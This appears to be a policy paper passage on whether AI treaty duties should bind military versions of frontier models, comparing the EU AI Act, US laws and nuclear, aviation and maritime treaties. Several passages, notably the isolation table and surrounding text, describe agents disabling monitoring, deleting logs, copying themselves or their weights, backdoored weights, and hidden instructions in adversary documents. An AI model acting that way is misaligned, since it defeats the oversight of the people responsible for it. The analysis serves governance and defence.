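Some objections to binding a defence version concern power rather than engineering. In February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, defends the principle that suppliers should not have such a veto, but not the way the government acted on it. Nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 fighter and then choose which missions it could fly. A company may decline to sell, and the government may buy elsewhere, but elected institutions should decide how the armed forces use what they have bought.

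The worry had some basis. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Any defence ministry would find that hard to accept during an operation. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

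This is a good argument against a company's veto because voters did not choose the company and cannot remove it. It does not work against a treaty duty, because the state has accepted that duty. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the approval of the president and two-thirds of the Senate, which gives it a much firmer democratic basis than a supplier's contract. Rozenshtein himself wants Congress to legislate, since only legislation would outlast a change of supplier or president. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, agree that the public needs new legal restrictions on any military uses of AI it finds unacceptable. An elected government could also decide to keep its defence models out of a treaty. The argument from authority supports its right to make that choice but does not show whether excluding those models is better than including them.

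The wording of the duty still matters. If a treaty binds only the company, and the company alone decides whether a government version passes, the company regains something close to a veto. The treaty can avoid this by placing the duty on the state, with a test that the ministry or another public body can run. Ministers may also dislike giving foreign inspectors a say over a military system. Doing so would reduce secrecy and freedom of action, but ministers can weigh those losses before they sign.

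### Would states that comply fall behind?

A government might accept all this and still fear that its rivals would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts and agencies would enforce an AI treaty while China's leaders ignored it, so the treaty would slow only one side. They also think inspectors could not catch the cheating. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and nothing an inspector could count has changed. (A footnote discloses that Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage, with editing by the authors.)

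The worry that only one side would comply applies to AI arms control in general. If China would ignore rules for its army, it could also ignore rules for its companies, so exempting defence versions would not save the treaty. But the worry is more reasonable for military copies, because they are harder to inspect than commercial ones.

How much a state loses by complying alone depends on the duty. Let *c* be the burden the duty places on a state, including any delay, *b* the benefit to that state from its own compliance, and *e* the added benefit when a rival also complies. Complying is worth *b* − *c* if the state does it alone and *b* + *e* − *c* if the rival also complies. If *b* is greater than *c*, the state should comply whatever its rival does. If *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *e*, complying is worthwhile only if the rival does too.

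Khlaaf and Myers West in effect argue that *b* is large. They think weaker safety standards could disadvantage the United States against China, because unreliable models lead to military mistakes and adversaries can exploit insecure ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also see poor reliability as a threat to military effectiveness. This is a good reply where the duty is to test a model or guard its weights. An army gains little from fielding an agent a month sooner if the agent disables its own monitoring, and a rival's intelligence service is the most likely to steal Version G.

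The reply is weaker for incident reports. A report to an international body may help everyone fix a shared fault, but it also shows rivals where a military system is vulnerable. Since most of the benefit goes to others, a state would reasonably want proof that other states were reporting too. Testing can also cause delays that matter in a war. A treaty could allow for that with deadlines or an emergency procedure, without exempting every defence version in peacetime.

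### What an isolated network blocks

Isolation is probably the best substitute a ministry has, and it would make Version G much safer. But it protects much better against outsiders than against anything already on the network.

| Danger | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|
| A stranger misuses the model | Blocks it, unless an insider helps |
| Spies copy the weights | Blocks remote theft, but not theft by staff or contractors |
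| The model copies itself to an outside server | Blocks it while the isolation holds |
| The supplier changes or disables the model | Blocks it, along with the supplier's help |
| Planted training data has left a hidden behaviour in the weights | None on the behaviour itself |
| An imported document contains hidden instructions to the model | None once the document is on the network |
| An agent disables monitoring or deletes files | None inside the network, though it limits the spread |

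A military deployment can cut a model off from its supplier's help. According to unrebutted evidence in the lawsuit, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model on the Pentagon's systems. The model also cannot change on its own, so earlier test results do not go out of date with time alone. But Anthropic cannot patch a fault in the weights as it would ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the department must then test and approve. If engineers found a dangerous tendency in the civilian version, the classified copy could therefore keep it for some time.

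Hidden instructions are a particular problem for intelligence work, because analysts routinely give a model documents that adversaries wrote. An adversary who expects this could hide an instruction to leave something out of the model's summary. Keeping the model offline doesn't prevent this, because the document reaches it through the ministry's own procedures.

Isolation protects least when the model works as an agent. Lin notes in the order that the risk of a model departing from people's intentions rises when it acts with little or no supervision. A model that only answers questions can mislead the analyst who reads the answer, but an agent with permission to move files and change settings can do damage before anyone reads its output. It does not need the internet to delete a log or copy itself to another machine in the same data centre. A classified network may also connect it to intelligence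 files and military planning tools, which a government would especially want to keep from an uncontrolled agent.

Somebody also has to check that the network is isolated. In the break-ins of mid-2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests were less isolated than the companies thought. Classified networks are presumably much better built, but a ministry that wanted to run Version G as an agent with fewer live safeguards should still be able to show that it had tested the barrier by having a capable model try to get through. Inside the barrier, the agent would need narrow permissions, logs it cannot edit and a person who approves any irreversible action.

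## What do existing AI laws say about a model with both civilian and military customers?

Existing AI laws mostly let the ministry decide whether to take precautions such as testing its network barrier and narrowing Version G's permissions. Several laws do bind the company that supplies G, because it also sells a powerful model to the public. Whether the company's duties extend to the ministry's copy often depends on a word or two in the law's text.

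The EU's AI Act is the most detailed of these laws. It regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A system is working software, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A general-purpose model is a trained model that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many systems. If the company sold C throughout Europe and supplied G to the German defence ministry, a lawyer would have to apply the Act first to the two systems and then to the model they share.

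### Systems used for defence

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems when they are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If the ministry runs G on a classified network to analyse intelligence, the Act's rules for AI systems don't apply. Nor do they apply if a contractor does this work, because the exemption holds regardless of who carries it out.

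The clause applies "with or without modification", so loosening the model makes no difference. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law, confirms that a civilian system falls outside the law when somebody puts it to military use. An army analyst's use of ordinary C for the same intelligence work is therefore exempt too, although the company must still make C comply as a civilian product.

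Another clause exempts some systems run abroad. Suppose American officers in Virginia run a copy of G that nobody supplies in the EU, and send the results to colleagues in Belgium for purely military use. The Act doesn't apply to that system, even though its output is used in Europe.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the company also offers G to police forces, the law applies to G and the company must make it comply. If the ministry lends G to an agency that coordinates flood relief, the law applies to that use, even if it is brief, and the agency is responsible for compliance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* add that someone must check compliance before the civilian use begins.

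The Commission, the EU's executive, also writes that the exclusion depends on the purpose, not on who is using the system. Paying pensions is hard to describe as a military purpose, so the Act may cover the ministry's pension letters, the use that worries people least, but not its cyber operations. In practice the Act requires little of software that drafts letters, but a treaty that copied the exclusion would also copy this odd result.

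Some critics think the law applies too late. In *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) reports that Aljosa Ajanovic, of the digital rights group EDRi, thinks that once a military system reaches civilian users, regulators cannot fully examine how developers trained it. This is more worrying for a system built in secret from the start than for G, because the company will have documented most of G's training when it prepared C for sale. Only the extra training for the ministry would be missing from the records.

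Emanuele Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, told Besliu that military AI is still governed, because defence suppliers have to meet procurement and certification standards. Those standards may well be strict, but other countries have no say in them.

### Does the exclusion cover the model as well?

The defence exclusion refers only to "AI systems", while two exclusions for research and development in the same article refer to "AI systems or AI models". This suggests that the drafters left models out of the defence clause on purpose, or at least that a court should read it that way. Legislators could have added models when they recently amended the AI Act, but they changed other parts of the article and left the defence clause as it was. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). On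 this reading, a company that supplies a general-purpose model to the German ministry has the duties of a model provider even if it has no civilian customers.

Good arguments also support the opposite reading. The paragraph containing the exclusion opens with a broader sentence that bars the whole regulation, including its rules for models, from affecting member states' powers over national security. Recital 24 also bases the exclusion on the EU's founding treaties and treats international law as the better framework for military AI. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, Cheverton (2025) writes that the Act "could never" apply directly to military uses, because the EU has no authority over them. It would also be strange if EU regulators had no authority over a targeting system but could demand paperwork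 about a model built only for that system.

Yet Cheverton also describes the Act as covering general-purpose models regardless of who uses them and how. Both statements can be true if the model duties govern how a company sells its model but not how an army uses it.

EU case law gives the narrower reading of the exclusion some support. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou (2024) explains that the EU's Court of Justice interprets security exceptions strictly. In 2020 the court held that the national security exception covers only what governments do themselves, without involving private companies. The AI Act's exclusion covers private companies too, so Vogiatzoglou thinks it arguably conflicts with that ruling. If the court agreed, a supplier would struggle to use the exclusion to avoid its own duties. But the ruling concerned national security, and the AI Act gives separate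 reasons for excluding defence, so the precedent would be more useful in a case about an intelligence agency than in one about an army.

Only the Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct, but the narrower one seems better for a model with both civilian and military customers, because a duty to test and document the model regulates a commercial product. The broader reading is more persuasive for a model that a company builds solely for an army.

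### C and G count as one model

The dispute matters less to a company that sells both versions, because selling the civilian one already brings the underlying model within the law. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its first large training run and includes anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do to it, before or after release.

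In the Commission's view, C and G are therefore two versions of one model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, gives the same interpretation, that further training by the original provider never creates a new model. The company could not exempt G from the law by renaming it and calling it a separate military product.

The most demanding duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The European Commission counts loss of control among the risks. A company can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for one, because it treats them as part of meeting the duties. The company could therefore use G's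 isolated network to help show that it has reduced the risk, but not to remove the classification. Of the laws discussed here, the Act comes closest to a weights rule.

The duties also begin only when a company first supplies the model on the EU market, for example by selling online access or copying the model onto a customer's computers. A company that sells only in America therefore has none. If a company sells C in Paris but supplies G only to the Pentagon, G still counts as a version of the same model, but it is much less certain that European regulators could get any information about it.

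The position changes if the ministry loosens the model itself. Under the guidelines, a customer normally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the ministry would have to use more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Training a model to refuse less takes far less than that, so neither the ministry nor its contractor would have a provider's duties for the changes it made.

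The European Commission calls this threshold "indicative"; the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The amount of computing used is a poor guide to systemic risk. The training that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned in Betley and colleagues' experiment would fall far below the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach it now and expects more to later. That helps with large modifications, but one that used little computing and made a model harder to control would still fall below the threshold.

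It can also be unclear who made the modification. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be important, for example where a customer trains a model through the company's online service. If the ministry loosened G that way, the company might still count as the modifier, and G would remain part of its model. If the ministry did the same training on its own servers, the threshold would apply, so the duties could fall on a different party even if the two copies were identical.

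### What the company would have to report about G

Companies can show that they meet the systemic-risk duties by following the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for safeguards that suit the way a company releases and distributes its model, such as refusals, filters and access limited to vetted users. It does not require every version to refuse the same requests, so the company could defend G's weaker refusals by pointing to the ministry's vetted staff, as long as it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

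The Code's reporting rules are stricter. Before release, a company must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on the model. The report must describe the versions on the market or in use and how their safeguards and risks differ, and list the subjects on which the company intends the model to refuse requests. This is much of what the public doesn't know about Claude Gov and the Pentagon's other models. If further training materially changes how the model tends to behave, the company must update the report. If it plans to put the changed version on the market, it must first complete a new risk assessment.

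But the company can redact whatever national security law requires it to. A lawful classification order probably qualifies, so the AI Office might learn very little about G beyond the fact that it exists. A ministry's preference for secrecy does not qualify, and an ordinary confidentiality clause does not seem to either.

Samwald and colleagues also ask companies to give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company is unlikely to hand over a classified model, but it could provide the version it makes for its own worst-case tests, like the one Anthropic made of Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators would learn how the model behaves without most of its refusals, but not how the ministry's training had changed it.

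The Code sets short deadlines for reporting serious incidents:

| Incident involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

These periods begin only when the company learns that the model was involved, and a supplier in Anthropic's position may never find out. Companies that sign the Code agree to make it easy for customers and others to report incidents to them, but a ministry has not signed it and can choose not to report an incident.

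The security duty has a similar gap. The company must protect the model until it deletes or publishes the weights, but this duty does not bind the ministry, which guards its own copy.

Under the Code, testing and reporting duties in effect apply to the model itself, while the choice of safeguards depends partly on the deployment. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

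### The Council of Europe's convention

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI treats national security and national defence differently. A state does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that it respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. The convention excludes matters of national defence entirely, without these conditions.

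If the German defence ministry uses G to plan operations, the convention therefore doesn't apply. If an intelligence agency uses G, the state can choose not to apply it, but only on those conditions. Vogiatzoglou points out that the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, so its members would still be answerable for violations that involve AI.

C is within the convention's scope, though a human rights text would have little bearing on loss of control. The convention's signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but it does not yet have enough ratifications to come into force.

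### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest of these developers must publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", which includes the risk of a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes one source of risk, lawful activity of the federal government, rather than a kind of system, as the EU does.

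If the Pentagon lawfully used G to attack a foreign network, the company would not have to count the damage as a catastrophic risk. But if G disabled its monitoring and attacked a network that nobody had chosen, it would be hard to call that the government's activity. The company's duties should still apply in that case, although the Pentagon might argue otherwise. The exclusion also mentions only the federal government, so it would not cover the German ministry.

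SB 53 also requires a company to publish a report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a model, though the company may redact information for national security. Whether G counts as substantially modified depends on how much its training changed. New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's approach, so the result for G should be similar.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In December 2026 the news site Transformer described three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If "release" means only making a model public, the company could send G to the Pentagon without approval. If it also covers supplying a single customer,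 the Commerce Department would have to approve the Pentagon's software, which the Pentagon would probably resist. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could examine the base model before the company made G from it, so an exemption for defence customers would matter less.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments from September 2026, concerns companies more than particular models. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could in principle examine how a company makes its government versions. But the commitments are voluntary, and an auditor without a security clearance could not inspect G on a classified network.

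### How civilian rules reach defence anyway

Exclusions for defence are common elsewhere too. Cheverton found in 2025 that China's existing and proposed rules did not cover the government's own use of AI, including military use, and expected Britain to exempt national security if it legislated. But Cheverton's main finding is that these exclusions are "porous" at best, because civilian rules can affect defence in three indirect ways.

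One way civilian AI rules can affect military models is through the market. A ministry that relies on commercial models can buy only what companies make, so if a civilian rule leads a company to change its base model, the government version changes too. If the company decides not to sell in Europe, European ministries may find it harder to get their own version. Apple, for example, held back AI features from European users, though it blamed a different EU law.

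The law of armed conflict governs military operations, but armed forces also recruit staff, pay wages and sign contracts. When G makes a mistake in that work, courts could decide who is liable by interpreting civilian law.

Civilian rules can also add costs for defence customers, since suppliers may pass on the expense of compliance. They can create security risks too. A public register of civilian models might help an adversary work out which one a military system is built on, even if the register omits every military system.

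The paper, sponsored by PrimerAI, an AI company with defence customers, mostly treats these effects as problems for defence, but some of them would be useful. Cheverton also advises ministries to adopt civilian safety tests and risk assessments to save time and money. A company that tests its base model thoroughly before selling C in Europe may find a tendency that G would otherwise have inherited, and fix it for both customers.

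Vogiatzoglou suggests that civilian rules might discourage suppliers from building separate military versions, because it might not be worth the expense to build one system that complies with the AI Act and another that doesn't have to. The existence of Claude Gov suggests that the expense can be worthwhile, at least for a customer as large as the Pentagon.

The table gives the likely results for the hypothetical company.

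| Instrument | What its duties attach to | Version C | Version G |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for systems | The system and its purpose | Covered, except when somebody uses it for defence | Excluded while its purposes are exclusively military, defence or national security |
| EU AI Act, rules for models | The model in all its versions, once it is on the EU market | Covered | Probably covered as a version of the same model; doubtful if the ministry retrains it |
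| EU Code of Practice | The same models, if the company signs | Testing, safeguards, security and reports | The company should report how G differs, subject to national security redactions |
| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | Activities involving AI systems | Within its scope | Excluded for national defence; optional for national security |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer and the catastrophic risks of its models | Covered | Covered, except for risk from lawful federal activity |
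| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals (not law) | Advanced models and their developers | Covered if advanced enough | Depends on the final definitions and exemptions |
| White House Accord | The company's internal controls | Voluntary commitments | Voluntary, and auditors may lack clearance |

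## How have earlier treaties treated equipment with both civilian and military users?

Since the 1940s, governments have agreed treaty duties for aircraft, uranium and ships, all of which have both civilian and military users. Some of these duties apply wherever the item goes, while others weaken or end when the armed forces take it over. Inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty also had to tell a banned weapon from a permitted one that looked much like it, a problem that an AI treaty might share.

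### Safeguards that follow the uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses records, measurements and inspections to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. It calls these checks "safeguards", a term that here does not mean software that blocks a request.

The IAEA's older safeguards system, known by its document number, INFCIRC/66, dates from the 1960s. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the text. The system applies safeguards to particular items that a state has imported or volunteered. The IAEA still has agreements of this kind with India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

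Suppose a country imports a reactor under such an agreement. Safeguards cover the fuel that came with it, any uranium the country mines itself and adds later, and the plutonium that forms inside. If the country moves that plutonium to a second reactor it built itself, safeguards also cover new plutonium produced there "by the use of" the old. That includes plutonium that forms when neutrons from the safeguarded fuel strike the country's own uranium.

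The second reactor may contain mostly unsafeguarded fuel, so the rules include a threshold. If at least 30% of the fissile isotopes in the reactor (the kinds of atom that sustain a chain reaction) are safeguarded, safeguards cover all the new plutonium. Below 30%, they cover only the same percentage of the plutonium. For example, if 20 kg of the reactor's 100 kg of fissile isotopes were safeguarded, safeguards would cover 2 kg of every 10 kg of plutonium produced.

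INFCIRC/66 suggests that a weights rule should define "derivative" broadly. The definition would include even a new model trained from scratch on C's answers, because that model is produced "by the use of" C, much like plutonium that forms in domestically mined uranium.

The threshold is harder to copy, because an inspector can't set aside part of a model as they could 2 kg of plutonium. Without one, the rule would spread to a great many models, since new models train on web text and a lot of that text now comes from AI models. A threshold based on quantity could also miss small training sets that matter, such as the one in Betley and colleagues' experiment.

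The IAEA's statute requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help to "further any military purpose", and INFCIRC/66 serves that aim. A treaty on model weights that copied this condition would outlaw Version G altogether. Drafters who want only to regulate Version G could adopt INFCIRC/66's rules for how duties spread and leave out the ban on military use.

Two of the older system's procedures suit weights better. A state normally cannot send safeguarded material abroad until the IAEA is satisfied that suitable safeguards will apply there, unless the material is going back to its supplier or qualifies for a limited exception. The agency also reviews a reactor's design again before any significant modification. The equivalent for G would be to withhold delivery until the ministry's state accepts its duties, and to review the loosening before it happens. Delivery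 is a good time to apply a rule because the company still controls the file, and afterwards the ministry can copy it without telling anyone.

### How a state takes uranium out of safeguards

States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons accept a broader system, based on INFCIRC/153 from 1972. It covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, wherever the material came from. Its only purpose is to check that none of this material goes into nuclear explosives. This leaves a gap for non-explosive military uses, above all submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 sets out how a state can take material out of safeguards for such a use.

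The state must first inform the IAEA, making clear that it has not already promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, as suppliers often require of buyers, and that it will not use the material in explosives while safeguards are off. The state and the agency then agree an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The IAEA's agreement covers timing, procedures and reporting, but it does not amount to approval of the military activity or give the agency classified knowledge of it.

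While the material is outside safeguards, the state has to keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition, and of any exports. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

This approach is appealing for a defence version because the ministry keeps its secrets while the item remains on record. The table shows how each condition applies to Version G.

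| Condition in paragraph 14 | Equivalent for Version G | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The state gives notice and confirms it has made no conflicting promise of peaceful use | The ministry gives notice and confirms that it did not accept the weights for civilian use only | Little, since this is mostly paperwork |
| The state promises not to use the material in explosives | The ministry promises not to put G to any use the treaty bans | Outsiders cannot see what G does on a classified network |
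| Safeguards stop only while the material is in the military activity | Duties stop only while G does exempt work | One copy can do exempt and ordinary work within the same hour |
| The IAEA knows how much material is outside safeguards and what it consists of | An international body knows how many copies exist and how the ministry's training changed them | Nobody can check the number of copies |
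| Safeguards return with the material | Duties return when a copy enters civilian use | A second copy can enter civilian use while the first stays in the ministry |

### The submarine talks

No state has put paragraph 14 into practice in the more than fifty years since the IAEA published it. Australia may be the first, through Article 14 of its own safeguards agreement. Under the AUKUS partnership with Britain and the United States, it plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones that carry only conventional weapons.

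Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating the arrangement in June 2026, including the layout of the areas in which inspectors would account for material, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). The AUKUS partners expect the IAEA to be able to confirm throughout the submarines' lives that Australia has diverted no declared material, misused no declared facility and hidden no nuclear activity. That goes further than paragraph 14, which requires at minimum only notice and totals. Until the parties publish the arrangement, nobody outside the talks can tell how inspectors would confirm this when the fuel is inside a submarine at sea.

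Under the partners' agreement, Britain and the United States can transfer nuclear material to Australia only once the arrangement is in place, according to an earlier statement by the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. This condition gives the partners a reason to complete the arrangement. A supplier of AI models could accept a similar condition, which would bind the supplier more strongly than a promise to settle the details after delivery.

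China keeps putting the programme on the agenda of the IAEA's governing board. A paper that the IAEA circulated in 2025 sets out the critics' case that AUKUS is unprecedented, because states with nuclear weapons would transfer large amounts of weapons-grade uranium, outside safeguards, to a state that has no such weapons. Britain replied for the three partners on 10 September, in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). It argued that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that the treaty permits transfers at any level of enrichment if the material is not for weapons. It also said that the finished arrangement would go to the board for "appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the board could reject it.

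The text supports the partners on the legal point, since paragraph 14 sets no limit on enrichment. The critics' stronger argument is that the clause is too general for a transfer on this scale. Drafters of an AI treaty could easily make the same mistake. They might exempt "military uses" with pension software in mind, then find ten years later that the exemption covers autonomous agents inside foreign networks.

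Brazil has built its programme largely at home and plans to use low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment to be suitable for bombs. It has been consulting the IAEA and a joint Argentine-Brazilian inspection agency since 2022, as Brazil (2026) told the NPT review conference in May. Its safeguards agreement differs from Australia's. Special procedures apply while the material is in use for propulsion, according to a Brazilian working paper published by the United Nations, whereas under paragraph 14 safeguards do not apply. The two approaches may turn out to be similar in practice. But for an AI treaty, a clause that modifies a duty is safer than one that removes it and relies on later talks to agree a replacement.

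In September, The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported that South Korea had also formally notified the IAEA of its wish to begin consultations under Article 14. South Korea hopes to launch a submarine in the mid-2030s. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, argues that the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programmes will all exploit critical weaknesses in the NPT and its safeguards.

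These governments have time for years of talks because submarines take so long to build. But under a 30-day target like Hegseth's, an arrangement negotiated separately for each version of an AI model would nearly always come too late. An AI treaty would need standard terms that a ministry could accept before the next model arrived.

### Why the accounts would not balance

Paragraph 14 relies on the fact that uranium cannot be in two places at once. Inspectors can calculate how much should remain in civilian hands:

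expected stock = opening stock + receipts − declared withdrawals.

If a country starts with 1,000 kg, receives no more and withdraws 200 kg for its navy, inspectors should find 800 kg, apart from small losses and measurement errors. If they find 700 kg, somebody has to explain the other 100 kg.

When a ministry takes a copy of a model, the company still has the original. The ministry could declare three copies but make thirty, and nothing would be missing. An international body could check the declaration only by finding the extra copies.

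Counting chips can partly substitute for counting copies of a model. A large model needs a lot of computing hardware to run, so inspectors who can count a data centre's chips can estimate how many copies could be running there. They could not detect a spare copy stored on a disk, and they would learn little from the count about which model the chips were running. The defence ministry may also regard the number of chips as secret.

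Reactors also use up their uranium over time, and under both IAEA systems safeguards end once the agency determines that the material has been consumed, has become practically irrecoverable, or is too dilute to matter. Using a model does not change its weights. Newer models may make it obsolete, but someone can still use it to attack a badly defended network. The duties on a copy therefore have no natural end until the ministry deletes it, and a ministry cannot easily prove that it has deleted its last copy.

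### Military aircraft and "due regard"

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3 exempts state aircraft, which include any aircraft used in military, customs or police services. Because the exemption depends on use, the convention applies to an aircraft flown by an airline but not to the same type flown by an air force on military service.

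The exemption leaves each government to decide how to build and run its military aircraft, with two conditions. A state aircraft needs permission to fly over or land in another country, and states must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their own state aircraft.

An AI treaty could adopt a similar clause that lets a ministry set its own rules for G but requires it to protect outside networks. This fits the concern about loss of control fairly well, since the harm could reach outsiders. The permission rule would be much harder to transfer, because an agent that attacks foreign networks is often meant to enter them without permission.

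But "due regard" is a vague standard, and each state applies it through its own regulations. Maluf-Mas (2025) links the exemption and the differences between national military rules to growing tension over military and reconnaissance flights in disputed airspace. Pilots and controllers can often see a military aircraft or detect it on radar, but the victims of a break-in by an AI agent may notice nothing, as Anthropic's cases showed. A due regard clause for AI would therefore also need a reporting duty, or the people it protects might never know that someone had violated it.

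### How military aircraft keep or lose civil certification

Air forces often buy civilian aircraft and modify them. The US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, for instance, is based on the Boeing 767 airliner. These aircraft are probably the closest physical parallel to Version G.

American law exempts military aircraft from the civil rules on certification, maintenance and operation, but the armed forces still ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil regulator, to certify many of their modified airliners. The FAA's *Guidance for Certification of Military and Special Mission Modifications and Equipment* (2010) explains that each service could approve the aircraft itself, but that the FAA and the services both think a modification should take account of the original civil design. The services' own policies therefore require FAA certification where it is efficient or practical. In 2004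 the FAA set up a special office in Wichita, Kansas, for this work.

According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures For Military Commercial Derivative Aircraft* (2015), the aim is to ensure that military changes do not affect the level of safety that comes from meeting the civil requirements. The armed services pay the FAA for its help and receive a certificate and continuing support, including reports of faults in service and airworthiness directives, which are orders to operators to correct an unsafe condition.

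The FAA can approve a piece of military equipment on board an aircraft, its installation and its operation, or only some of these. Sometimes it approves just the structure or wiring that the equipment will use. It may refuse to consider equipment that is dangerous by design, such as dispensers that release flares to draw missiles away, and the military's own airworthiness authority then has to decide whether to approve it.

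An aircraft can lose the benefit of civil certification because of how the military modifies it or how it flies it. If the changes cannot meet the civil standards well enough to assure basic safety, the FAA may decline the project. If they are so extensive that engineers would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the FAA treats the result as a new aircraft rather than a derivative. If the air force routinely flies the aircraft outside the limits in its approved flight manual, for example at greater weights or higher speeds, the civil certificate is no longer valid assurance of its safety. The military authority must then approve the aircraft and may have to test it fully.

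Much of this would transfer well. A civilian regulator could examine the base model and leave the ministry to judge whether G picks out the right vehicles in a photograph. Test results for C would count as evidence about G only if the retraining was limited and the ministry used G under the tested conditions. If the ministry gave G new tools or less supervision, the old results would no longer apply.

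The arrangement's main weakness is that it is voluntary. Air forces accept it partly because civil regulators know the airliner well and have decades of records on how its parts fail. No regulator knows a frontier model that well. A flight manual also lists measurable limits, while nobody can yet write down a maximum safe workload for an AI agent.

Selling a military aircraft does not by itself make it a civil one. The FAA has a separate process for certifying military-derived aircraft in its "restricted" category, which allows special civilian work such as spraying crops but not ordinary passenger service.

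G would need a similar barrier, but it would be much harder to maintain. An aircraft has a serial number and needs a runway, so somebody would notice if it returned to civilian use, whereas a copy of G's weights could enter civilian use unnoticed. A contractor could also train a civilian model on G's answers, and that model would pick up some of G's behaviour without anyone moving the weights.

### Warships and pollution

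MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, partly exempts military and other government ships. Under Article 3, the treaty does not apply to warships, naval auxiliaries and other ships that a state owns or operates, as long as they are "for the time being" used only for non-commercial government service. But each state must still take measures to make these ships act consistently with the treaty "so far as is reasonable and practicable", without impairing their operations or capabilities.

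The words "for the time being" cover changes of use. If a government charters out a supply ship to carry commercial cargo, the full treaty applies during the charter, without a special arrangement like the one in paragraph 14.

Each state decides what is reasonable for its own navy, which weakens the duty to act consistently with MARPOL. Domestic law can strengthen that duty. In the Marine Plastic Pollution Research and Control Act of 1987, the US Congress extended MARPOL's rules on rubbish to the Navy, which the treaty exempts, and gave it several years to comply. Congress later postponed the deadline, so the Navy kept some freedom, within limits set by elected politicians.

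For G, a MARPOL clause would require the ministry to follow the civilian duties except where they interfere with its operations. The ministry could hardly argue that testing for resistance to shutdown does so, although it could argue this about a filter that blocks questions on nerve agents. But it would decide both cases itself, and other states would have little evidence beyond its word.

Exempting warships from pollution rules is also less risky than exempting military AI models from rules meant to prevent loss of control. Damage from ship pollution is mostly cumulative, so if warships discharge a small share of the world's oily water, exempting them gives up only a small share of the benefit to the sea. With AI models, a single badly supervised copy could cause most of the harm, so a loose standard that is adequate for a fleet's rubbish may not be adequate for an autonomous agent with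 access to weapons plans.

### Two missiles with a similar first stage

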